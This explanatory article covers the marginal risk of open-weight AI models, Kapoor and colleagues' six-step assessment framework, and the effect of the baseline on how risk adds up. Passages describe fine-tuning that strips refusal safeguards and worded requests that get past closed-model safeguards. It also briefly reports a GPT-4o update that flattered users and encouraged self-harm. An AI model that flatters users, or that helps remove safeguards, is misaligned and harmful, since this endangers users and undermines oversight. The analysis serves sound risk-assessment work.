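# Marginal Risk of Open-Weight AI Models and the Effect of Withdrawing a Model

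## Open weights, closed services and three kinds of withdrawal

The marginal risk of an AI model is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. Researchers developed the idea mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer who publishes one cannot take it back and so has to judge the danger beforehand. When a government or developer withdraws a model, the gain in safety likewise depends on what its users can turn to instead. This question became practical in June 2026 with the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Assessing either the release or the withdrawal of a model starts from what the model consists of, who holds it and what the holder can do with it.

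### What weights are, and what it takes to run a model

A large AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers using a very large collection of examples until the network's outputs are good enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with over 100 contributing experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys is stored in the weights, which are a set of computer files. Anyone with the files, a suitable machine and free software can run the model without repeating any of the training.

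The files vary widely in size. The six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) range from one with 0.9 billion parameters (here, another word for weights) in a 2.2-gigabyte file to one with 375 billion in 758 gigabytes. The smallest would fit on a phone. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes the mid-sized Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It takes up 51.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte), or 28.8 in a version that stores each number less precisely. One data-centre chip can hold either version.

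Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the other extreme. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight release when the latest revision of *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) appeared. The published files use four bits per parameter, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes, not counting the parts that Moonshot stores at higher precision. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has a deployment recipe (*Kimi K3*, 2026) that includes a set-up of two linked servers with Nvidia H200 chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, which collects technical data on running models, Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run. The smaller set-up is probably for getting the model to run at all, and the larger one for serving many customers quickly.

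Open weights are free to download, but running the model costs money. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which concerns whether a developer makes a component available and to whom, from access, which also includes the money, equipment and skill a person needs to use it. Most people who use a model like Kimi K3 will pay a hosting company to run it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a model with public weights to its own customers. Amazon and Microsoft do so, as do specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks, and competition among them pushes the price toward the cost of computing. A person without the hardware to run an open-weight model can therefore still use it through a supplier that the developer does not run.

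### From internal use to free download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of model release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues give examples for a similar scale. At the closed end, only Google's own staff use its Flamingo model. The public can use Midjourney's image generator, but only through the company's own application. Anthropic offers Claude 4 through a programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI goes slightly further with GPT-5 by letting customers adapt the model through an API, but it keeps the weights.

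The next, larger step is to release the model's weights as files that anyone can download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with R1. Some developers also release the materials they used to build the model. The K2-Horizon release, for example, includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code, and 380 versions of the model saved at different points in training.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use essentially this split in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and call it "reductive, but useful". They draw the line at the weights because a developer who releases them gives up exclusive control over what happens to the model. Under their definition, an open model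 need not come with code or data, and its licence may restrict how people use it. Such omissions and restrictions make "open source" the wrong name for most downloadable models. Meta's licences for Llama, for example, contain restrictions, and Meta does not publish the training code.

A model can go from closed to open weights within days. Moonshot AI's announcement *Kimi K3* (16 July 2026) offered the model through the company's own applications and API and promised the full weights by 27 July. The weights became public on 26 July, so the model was closed for its first ten days.

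### The five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the risks of openness to five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones.

With broader access, the developer largely loses the power to choose its users. A licence can limit who may use a model, but the developer has little means of checking who does. In March 2023, for example, the weights of Meta's LLaMA 1 spread beyond the researchers Meta had intended them for. Many people still can't use open weights because they lack the expertise or computing power.

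Customizability means that anyone who holds the weights can alter the model by compressing it, removing parts of it, or training it further. Small teams adapt models this way for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes when they could not afford to train a model from scratch. Holders of the weights can also change the model's safety behaviour, as they can any other behaviour. Some closed developers sell a limited form of customization, on their own terms and usually at a higher price.

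The third property is local use. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines, without sending patient records or client files to another company. A small organisation can do this with a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, but Kimi K3 requires something close to a data centre.

The fourth property is that the developer cannot rescind access. The developer and the sites that distribute the weights can stop further downloads from those sites, but they cannot delete the copies that people already have, and people can pass these directly from one computer to another. The provider of a closed model can also roll out a correction to every user at once, as Bengio and colleagues note, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people install it. Permanent access does benefit scientists, who can repeat their experiments on a model as long as they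 have the weights. They lose that ability when a closed developer retires a model, as closed developers regularly do.

Finally, the developer does not see what people do with the model. Monitoring depends on where the model runs. On a private machine, only the owner sees how it is used. A general cloud company rents out computers on which customers may run any model, whereas a dedicated model host knows which models its customers are using. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with such hosts.

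Most of these properties come in degrees. A 2.2-gigabyte file has all five in full. Kimi K3's hardware costs narrow access, make local use rare and send most users to a host that could in principle monitor them. But size does little to make a model easier to rescind, because the model stays in circulation if a few well-equipped hosts keep their copies. Closed models stay closed only as long as their developers keep the weights secure. Stolen weights would be just as hard to recall, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

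### Fine-tuning, safeguards and distillation

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to make it better at one kind of task or to change how it behaves. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did, which is why so many people besides the original developers do it.

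Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse. The developer builds some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, namely filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account suspension. The provider of a closed model operates all of these surrounding safeguards, but an open-weight model has them only if whoever runs it sets them up. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies of this and describe the provider's safeguards as "no longer universally enforceable".

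When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, that training is part of the released weights, but someone who has the weights can remove it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them laborious. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

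It is still unclear how difficult developers can make harmful fine-tuning of open-weight models. One approach is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. However, Casper and colleagues also cite a test on gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, in which such filtering was ineffective. The safeguards of closed models are not secure either. Attackers still often get past them with cleverly worded requests, and customers who are allowed to fine-tune a closed model can weaken its refusals. But the provider of a closed model has a chance to notice and respond.

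Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student copies part of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek, for example, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on outputs of its own, much larger R1. Because distillation requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, customers of a closed service can copy part of a model's ability even when its developer keeps the weights private. According to the Manhattan Institute, fear of distillation is part of the reason the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models.

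### Shutdown, delisting and withholding

People use the word "withdrawal" for three different acts.

A shutdown switches off the service through which users reach a closed model. The weights have never left the servers of the developer or its partners, so nobody can use the model after that. Closed developers routinely do this when they retire a model. They can also do it for safety reasons, or restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI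 could have published a corrected version, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

Delisting removes published weights from a hosting site. A translation agency that has already downloaded a model to its own server can keep using it after the model's page disappears. Its copy works without any connection to the site, and the agency could give that copy to someone else. A commercial host with its own copy can also carry on, unless the law or the licence prevents it. Delisting mainly affects people who have not yet downloaded the model. Bengio and colleagues regard delisting as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not find another source, while a motivated person can still look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

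Withholding is a decision, before release, not to publish a model or its weights. For example, a company may test a new model, dislike the results and keep the model for its own staff. Outsiders lose nothing because they never had access. A developer can also withhold only the weights, offering a hosted service first and watching how people use it before deciding whether to allow downloads. Moonshot was in that position during the ten days in July 2026. It could still have withheld Kimi K3's weights, and shutting down the service would have left outsiders with nothing to run. After 26 July, closing its own service would only have sent users to other hosts. A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones, which is a reason for caution whenever there is little evidence about a model.

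Even a shutdown ends access to only one model. Someone who used it to draft letters will switch to another chatbot the same day, and someone with a harmful purpose can look for a substitute too. Whether the substitute is good enough for that purpose, and how soon a better one will arrive, matters as much as whether the shutdown works.

The comparison therefore has to cover both what a release adds and what a withdrawal takes away, given the copies that survive it and the other models still available. For releases, Kapoor and colleagues offer a six-step framework for assessing how far an open model increases the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search.

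## How a marginal-risk assessment is carried out

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds, whether large or small. Kapoor and colleagues assess it for one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps: threat identification, existing risk, existing defences, evidence of marginal risk, ease of defending against new risk, and uncertainty and assumptions. They took the approach from threat modelling, in which computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them.

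Kapoor and colleagues wanted a fixed procedure partly because of a dispute over biological weapons. In October 2023, Gopal and colleagues at MIT examined what a malicious user could learn from an open language model about obtaining pathogens that cause pandemics, and concluded that model weights should not spread. They did not compare this with what the same user could find on the internet. OpenAI and the research institute RAND each made that comparison in studies published in January 2024, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people who had only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues call the MIT study "a cautionary tale" about leaving out the comparison.

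They worked two examples through all six steps. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for security flaws. They judged it considerable for digitally altered intimate imagery, meaning sexual images made from pictures of a real person without that person's consent.

### Defining the threat

An assessment usually starts from a broad worry, such as "open models will help hackers". The first step is to specify the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who might try, and what resources they have. Resources matter because a lone hacker and a state-sponsored team use different methods, and a model that helps one may be of little use to the other.

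Analysts who don't specify the threat they are assessing tend to lump different threats together. For example, writing malware and finding vulnerabilities are both cybersecurity risks, but Kapoor and colleagues call for a separate analysis of each. Otherwise, evidence about one gets used to support a conclusion about the other.

For vulnerability detection, the possible attackers are individuals, small groups and state-sponsored teams looking for flaws to exploit. For intimate imagery, they are mostly individuals, or groups that organise on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target public figures and people they know.

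### Existing risk and existing defences

The second step is to establish how much of the harm occurs without open models. The analyst collects incidents, statistics and descriptions of the tools already in use to set a baseline for measuring any increase in risk. Without this baseline, the analyst would mistake existing harm for new harm. The MIT study had this problem, since much of the information about pathogens that the model could provide was already public.

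The third step is to identify the technical measures and laws that already limit the harm. This should show which attacks would fail even with a model's help. Email providers, for instance, scan messages for signs of phishing, and operating systems warn users about suspicious downloads. An analyst who ignores these defences will overstate the risk by counting every fraudulent email a model can write as a successful attack.

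Attackers had automated the search for vulnerabilities long before language models. They had fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unexpected inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a system can be broken into. They also had an advantage because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the defender has to protect against all of them. But defenders could run the same tools first and repair what they found. Many also layered their protections so that one flaw would not open the whole system, and paid outsiders bug bounties for reporting flaws.

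Altered intimate images also have a long history. People made them with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping programs that needed less skill. By 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Some offenders used such images for extortion. The defences were weaker than in cybersecurity. The software ran on ordinary devices and had already spread widely, so most protection came from platforms that removed images after someone posted them. A nonprofit, Stop NCII, coordinated these removals across platforms.

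### What open models add

In the fourth step, the analyst combines the first three results with evidence about open models. Sometimes a model only duplicates what people can already do, for example by repeating biological information from Wikipedia. In other cases it adds an attack that existing defences handle well. The risk is serious when the model makes a new kind of harm possible, or increases an existing kind so much that the defences cannot keep up. Kapoor and colleagues give AI-generated child sexual abuse material as a possible example of such an increase, because the volume may overwhelm the police. Without this step, an assessment can show that a model could cause harm, but not that releasing it increases the risk.

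An assessment can compare an open release with the world as it is or with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through an API. In the second case, the analyst has to examine how well the API's safeguards work rather than assume that a closed model is safe. For example, a filter on the model's answers has little to detect in spear-phishing (fraud by emails tailored to the recipient), because the text may be harmless and the sender can add a dangerous link later. A closed provider still has account details and can notice one customer requesting thousands of similar emails, but nobody has that information about a private copy of an open model. Keeping the model closed therefore helps, but less than it would if the safeguards were fully effective.

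*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing marginal risk in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models to detect vulnerabilities. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. Closed models also had no clear safety advantage, because security engineers routinely look for flaws in code, and a provider that wanted to block attackers would first have to tell them apart from legitimate customers. As an illustration, the researchers gave a piece of code with a recently reported flaw to ChatGPT, a closed service, and to Llama 2, an open model. Both identified the flaw as a buffer overflow,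 in which a program writes more data to a reserved space than the space can hold. This single demonstration did not measure how well either model finds flaws.

The evidence on intimate imagery was quite different. Over the previous two years, people had used open models to make vast numbers of such images. They could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share it, and others could then use it with far less skill than Photoshop requires. Closed image services could enforce restrictions that users of open models easily got around. There were also identifiable victims. In 2023, for example, fake nude images of teenage girls circulated in a Spanish town.

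### New defences and stated assumptions

In the fifth step, assessors estimate how much of the added risk found in the fourth would remain after defenders respond. They consider how easily defenders could introduce new measures or improve existing ones, including measures that use open models. Skipping this step means assuming that today's defences will not change, which can make a temporary problem look permanent. Assessors may also overlook an easier remedy outside the model, such as action by the platforms on which harmful content spreads.

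Language models looked promising for vulnerability detection. A Google team had already used them to extend the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and the company's malware-scanning service, VirusTotal, used them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they stand to gain more from fast automated analysis.

Far fewer defenses were available against intimate imagery. Kapoor and colleagues did not think it generally feasible to stop image models from spreading, because many of them run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They considered it feasible to act against models fine-tuned specifically to make intimate images, and against distribution of the images. Several legislatures had proposed penalties, but it was uncertain how much the laws would achieve because offenders can share images anonymously or through encrypted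 services.

The sixth step is to write down what the analyst does not know and the assumptions behind the verdict, such as how fast models will improve or how far the cost of running them will fall. Readers can then see under which conditions the verdict holds. If the assumptions are left unstated, two researchers can disagree without discovering why, and people may keep citing a verdict after its conditions have changed.

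The finding of low marginal risk for vulnerability detection depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. For intimate imagery, the main point was that people would keep misusing models already released, even if every future model had robust safeguards. Moderation by the large platforms would also not reach small, anonymous and encrypted ones.

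### Why the two verdicts differ

The two cases are fairly similar through the first three steps. In both, people had been doing the harm for years with other tools, and others were already trying to prevent it. The verdicts differ because of the fourth step, where there were many documented examples of altered images made with open models but no confirmed instance of an attacker using one to find vulnerabilities.

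The comparison with closed models also gave different results for sexual images of real people and for vulnerability detection. A request for a sexual image of a real person is recognisable as misuse, so a closed service can refuse it, and an open model removes an effective barrier. A request to find flaws in code could come from an attacker or a defender, so a closed service would allow many such requests, and an open model removes less of a barrier. The fifth step increased the difference between the two cases, because defenders can also use vulnerability detection, while an image generator does not help the victims of altered images.

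Even in 2024, the verdict of low marginal risk was the less certain of the two, because it rested partly on a lack of known cases and nobody can observe what people do with private copies of a model.

That verdict describes the open models of early 2024 and should not be cited as a judgement on later ones. Kapoor and colleagues warned that minimal marginal risk at the time did not rule out risk in the future. Anyone assessing a current model for its use in cyberattacks has to repeat the same steps with later evidence. Step four draws on recorded attacks and tests of ability, step five considers how fast defenders repair their systems, and step six re-examines the three assumptions. One source of evidence for step four is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open and closed models then available. But the overall answer remains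 open, and in the August 2026 version of their paper, Casper and colleagues still called it unclear how much risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

Later evidence on imagery agrees with the 2024 verdict. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This offence differs from the one in the worked example, but both rely on the freedom to modify a model.

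### The review of seven studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to check earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse: Hazell on spear-phishing, Seger and colleagues on malware, Musser on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues on biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone on voice-cloning scams, Lakatos on intimate imagery, and Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff on child sexual abuse material. They recorded whether each study covered each step fully, partly or not at all.

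| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Seger and colleagues | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Musser | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Gopal and colleagues | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
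| Lakatos | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Thiel and colleagues | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies described the threat clearly, but four offered no evidence on marginal risk. Musser, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not estimate the cost of spreading it, which involves running fake accounts and evading moderation. Kapoor and colleagues expect that cost to be much larger. Gopal and colleagues discussed some obstacles to making a pathogen, such as the small number of researchers able to assemble an influenza virus, but left out controls on buying the raw materials.

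Thiel and colleagues carried out the only complete assessment. They first established a baseline from forums dedicated to child sexual abuse material, where less than 1 percent of the material was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then described the existing defences, including laws and the digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images. Most of the computer-generated material came from the openly available Stable Diffusion models, and they explained that watermarks offered little protection there because users had disabled them. They also listed the harms that an increase in such material would bring: new images of children whom offenders had already abused, more work for moderators and police, and an excuse for people caught with real material, who could claim it was artificial. Finally, they examined the weaknesses of possible new defences and noted that the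 legal status of computer-generated images was uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues call a study "incomplete" if it is insufficient on its own to demonstrate that open models increase the risk to society, which does not necessarily mean its analysis is flawed. A study can be right about the cost of writing propaganda and still leave the marginal risk unknown. An incomplete study does not show that the risk is low, either. The review is also weak evidence of how common such gaps are in the field as a whole, because the reviewers picked a single study for each misuse and did not require it to have compared open models with anything.

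Some of the reviewers worked for organisations that benefit if people who want to restrict open models must first prove a marginal risk. The 25 authors came from 16 organisations. The two lead authors worked at Princeton and Stanford, but others worked at Meta and EleutherAI, which publish open models, at Hugging Face and GitHub, which host them, and at Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative. The authors wrote in a personal capacity and published reasons for every score, so a sceptical reader can check them against the original studies. Their verdict on intimate imagery also went against open models.

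### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues state three limits of the framework. First, it provides no method for weighing risks against benefits. Suppose a release would slightly increase fraud but also let hospitals analyse patient records on their own machines. The six steps help estimate the increase in fraud, but they do not show whether the release is worth it, or what society would lose if the developer withheld the model. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues do not regard the framework as complete guidance for release decisions.

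The framework also works only for known risks, because an analyst has to name a threat at the first step. This limitation matters most for open weights, since their release can't be undone if someone later discovers a new misuse.

The third limit is that the framework can show where cooperation would help but cannot bring it about. To reduce the harm from intimate imagery, the developers of open models would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share image models.

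It also covers only intentional misuse and excludes scenarios in which AI systems take over. Accidents need a separate analysis. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes two kinds of accident that matter for open weights. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. And when many products use the same open model, a flaw in that model reaches all of them.

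### Later versions of the framework

In March 2024, Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), by the same lead authors, presented a shorter version of the scheme to the US government. This version had five parts and combined existing attacks and existing defences as "background conditions", but its content was otherwise much the same.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted marginal risk as the approach for its report on open models. Organisations that had sent comments, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, generally supported this approach. NTIA made the definition stricter. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, is greater than the risk from other technology and from smaller AI models, and comes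 from future open models over and above those already released.

The last condition suits decisions about restrictions, since a government can do little about weights that people already have. But it makes the evidence hard to obtain, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. NTIA acknowledged that evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate greater openness.

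Other researchers have tried to replace verdicts such as "low" and "considerable" with numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the analyst divides a scenario into separate quantities and estimates each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. The analyst then estimates the same quantities with language models in use and subtracts the first total from the second to get the marginal risk.

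*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to specific combinations of attacker, target and method. In one scenario, criminals break into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing application and then extort it with ransomware. The calculation uses a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of the individual events in an attack and makes it easier to see which estimate two analysts disagree about. However, the paper compares a baseline with no significant use of AI to a case in which every attacker makes full use of it. The difference is the effect of AI as a whole, and the release of one open model would account for only part of it.

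Tse and colleagues organise the assessment around four factors: where people deploy a model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how resilient society is. These factors overlap heavily with the six steps. Their main addition is a rule for acting under uncertainty. They recommend that test results trigger precautions at a lower level of capability than for a closed model, because a developer has few controls left after releasing the weights.

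Evaluation of open-weight models is still limited in practice. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing these models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

### Objections to marginal risk

The bluntest criticism comes from *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. It describes a hypothetical biological laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's conduct would be no more acceptable if its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless. The essay argues that AI developers who consider only their marginal contribution are likewise using other developers' conduct as an excuse, when they should be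 agreeing with one another not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

A reader's reply to the essay shows that a marginal risk can look small even when the total risk is very high. In its example, three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and whichever system comes first has only a 10 percent chance of being safe. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 99.2 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 times that, or about 89.3 percent. With two developers it would be 86.4 percent. The third developer therefore adds less than 3 percentage points and could describe its marginal risk as modest.

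The essay mainly addresses companies that build the most advanced models, and it objects to a way of making decisions more than to the six steps. One can measure the risk a model adds without concluding that a small addition is acceptable. NTIA explicitly rejected that inference, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The objection is still a good reason for a developer to report the total risk alongside the marginal one, particularly where several developers could reduce the total by acting together.

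Another difficulty is that Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines in their framework and do not say which one a release decision should use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline shifts as new models appear, the total risk can keep rising undetected.

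## Choosing the baseline, and how small increases add up

Marginal risk is the risk if a developer publishes a model minus the risk if the developer does not. Tests of the model help to estimate the first, but the estimate of the second depends on what the assessor assumes people would use instead. Changing that assumption can turn a large increase in risk into a small one, or even an apparent decrease, for the same model.

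### One model against four baselines

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model. In tests, people using the model succeed at a harmful task 20 percent of the time. The table compares that result with four alternatives.

| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline | Marginal figure | Question for which the comparison is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | +15 points | How much does AI of this quality add to what people could do without it? |
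| Best open-weight model already public | 18% | +2 points | What would this release add for people who can already download a model? |
| Closed model with safeguards | 12% | +8 points | What would someone gain by leaving a protected service for this model? |
| Strongest model without safeguards | 30% | −10 points | How far is this model from the most dangerous one in existence? |

Tests of biological, chemical and cyber risks usually compare a model with web search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This comparison is a poor guide to what a single release adds, because earlier models may already have supplied most of the 15 points. To assess a single release, the paper suggests comparing the new model with other available language models.

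The 8-point increase over the closed model may reflect differences in ability as well as in safeguards. To isolate the effect of publishing the weights, the developer would have to compare the new model with the same model offered only through its API.

The negative figure does not mean that the release would make anyone safer, because a person who already has the stronger model can keep using it. For that person, the release adds nothing. If the stronger model exists only on its developer's servers, outsiders cannot use it, so it is the wrong baseline for them. For an attacker who knows every option and can use any of them, the change in success rate is the new model's rate minus the best rate already available, or zero if the new model is worse. The change is 2 points if the best alternative is the existing open-weight model, and zero if the strongest model is also public.

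*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period, which depends on the success rate, how many people try and how much damage each success does. If 100 people attempt the task in a year, a rise of 2 percentage points in the success rate means two more successes. A free and well-publicised download might attract another 50 people to try, and the comparison of success rates would not count them.

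Developers do not agree on a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists four that are in use or proposed: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into "pre-AI", such as the technology of 2023, and "post-AI", which include the most risk-enabling models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which kind they used.

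The choice of baseline also affects how much responsibility a company bears for its earlier releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the question of whether a baseline that includes current AI should count the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. If the developer in the example had itself published the 18 percent model a year earlier, counting that model would reduce the marginal figure from 15 points to 2, and the new release would appear to add little risk.

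### How small increases compound

The 13-point gap between web search and the best open-weight model could have come from six or seven releases that each added about 2 points. Each would have looked as modest as the new one. The main objection to judging releases one at a time is that successive increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk even if each appears acceptable, as Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

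Suppose there are ten releases, each 10 percent riskier than the last. The risk after the tenth is 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6, times the starting level. From a success rate of 5 percent, the first release adds half a percentage point and the tenth adds about 1.2, which brings the rate to about 13 percent. A developer that approves any increase of up to 2 points would approve all ten. If the pattern continued, it would first refuse the sixteenth, by which time the rate would have more than quadrupled. A developer that approves any release no more than 10 percent riskier than the last would never refuse one.

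The multiplication assumes that each release is better at the task than all earlier ones and that defences do not improve. Ten equally capable models would add much less risk, mainly by reaching people who had not found the earlier ones. Better defences could also reduce the number of successful attacks while models improve. The arithmetic therefore shows how a rule applied to each release separately can fail, but it does not estimate how fast risk is rising, and Bengio and colleagues give no measured rate either.

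They support the point with Alaga and Chen's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), presented at a workshop on technical AI governance, and Ajuzieogu's *The Term Structure of AI Risk* (2025), on economic methods for pricing long-term uncertainty about AI. The abstract on pre-AI and post-AI baselines appears to describe Alaga and Chen's paper under another title. The abstract warns of an environment where each model seems "incrementally safe" while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

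*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also cites Alaga and Chen for its warning about shifting baselines, so these statements are not independent confirmations. Before Alaga and Chen, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* had warned that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. It specifically rejected making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous release, calling this a "slippery slope".

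### Fixed baselines, total limits and periodic review

One response is to measure every release against the same baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, does this for one of its thresholds. The threshold concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. With that baseline, later models from Anthropic or its rivals don't make the same ability count as a smaller increase in risk.

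A fixed baseline shows how small increases add up. In the sequence of ten releases, the last would show a rise of 160 percent instead of 10 percent. But the developer can't use that figure to judge what withholding the last model would achieve, because the nine earlier models would remain available. In the first example, a developer that withheld its model because it scored 15 points above web search would prevent at most the 2 points that the model adds over those already available to download. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time, since testers cannot easily recreate the internet as it was in 2023.

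A limit on cumulative risk goes further by setting a point at which releases must stop. If the limit were twice the starting level, the first seven releases would be allowed because they would raise risk to 1.95 times that level, but the eighth would raise it to 2.14 times and exceed the limit. This answers the objection if someone can measure the total risk and enforce the limit. It also creates a dispute over who may use the allowance. The developer of the eighth model could object that the first seven had used it up, perhaps on models that benefited society less. If each developer applied the limit only to its own releases, several could stay within it while the total risk went well beyond it.

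*CENTRY* proposes a "risk budget", but that budget allocates limits among the components of one AI system. A budget for a series of open-weight releases would need an authority with power over many developers. If the releases exceeded the budget, only better defences could bring the total risk back down.

Developers are also far from stating a risk limit that others could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they define the risk they will tolerate in terms outsiders can verify, and every company scored below 25 percent.

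Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly check whether the trend in capabilities has shifted the appropriate threshold for release. They also call for new tests after any material change, such as one in the training data, the model's ability to use tools, or how the developer releases it. These reviews can catch changes that nobody foresaw when setting the threshold.

But a review can move a threshold in either direction. Reviewers who compare a new model only with last year's may decide that the world has adapted and allow more risk. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. According to its version history, the May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat of concern more closely (Anthropic, 2026). This may well be an improvement, but readers can judge it only by comparing the versions.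 Periodic review therefore needs a fixed baseline for measuring how far the threshold has moved and a limit on the total change, because review alone only postpones the objection until the next review.

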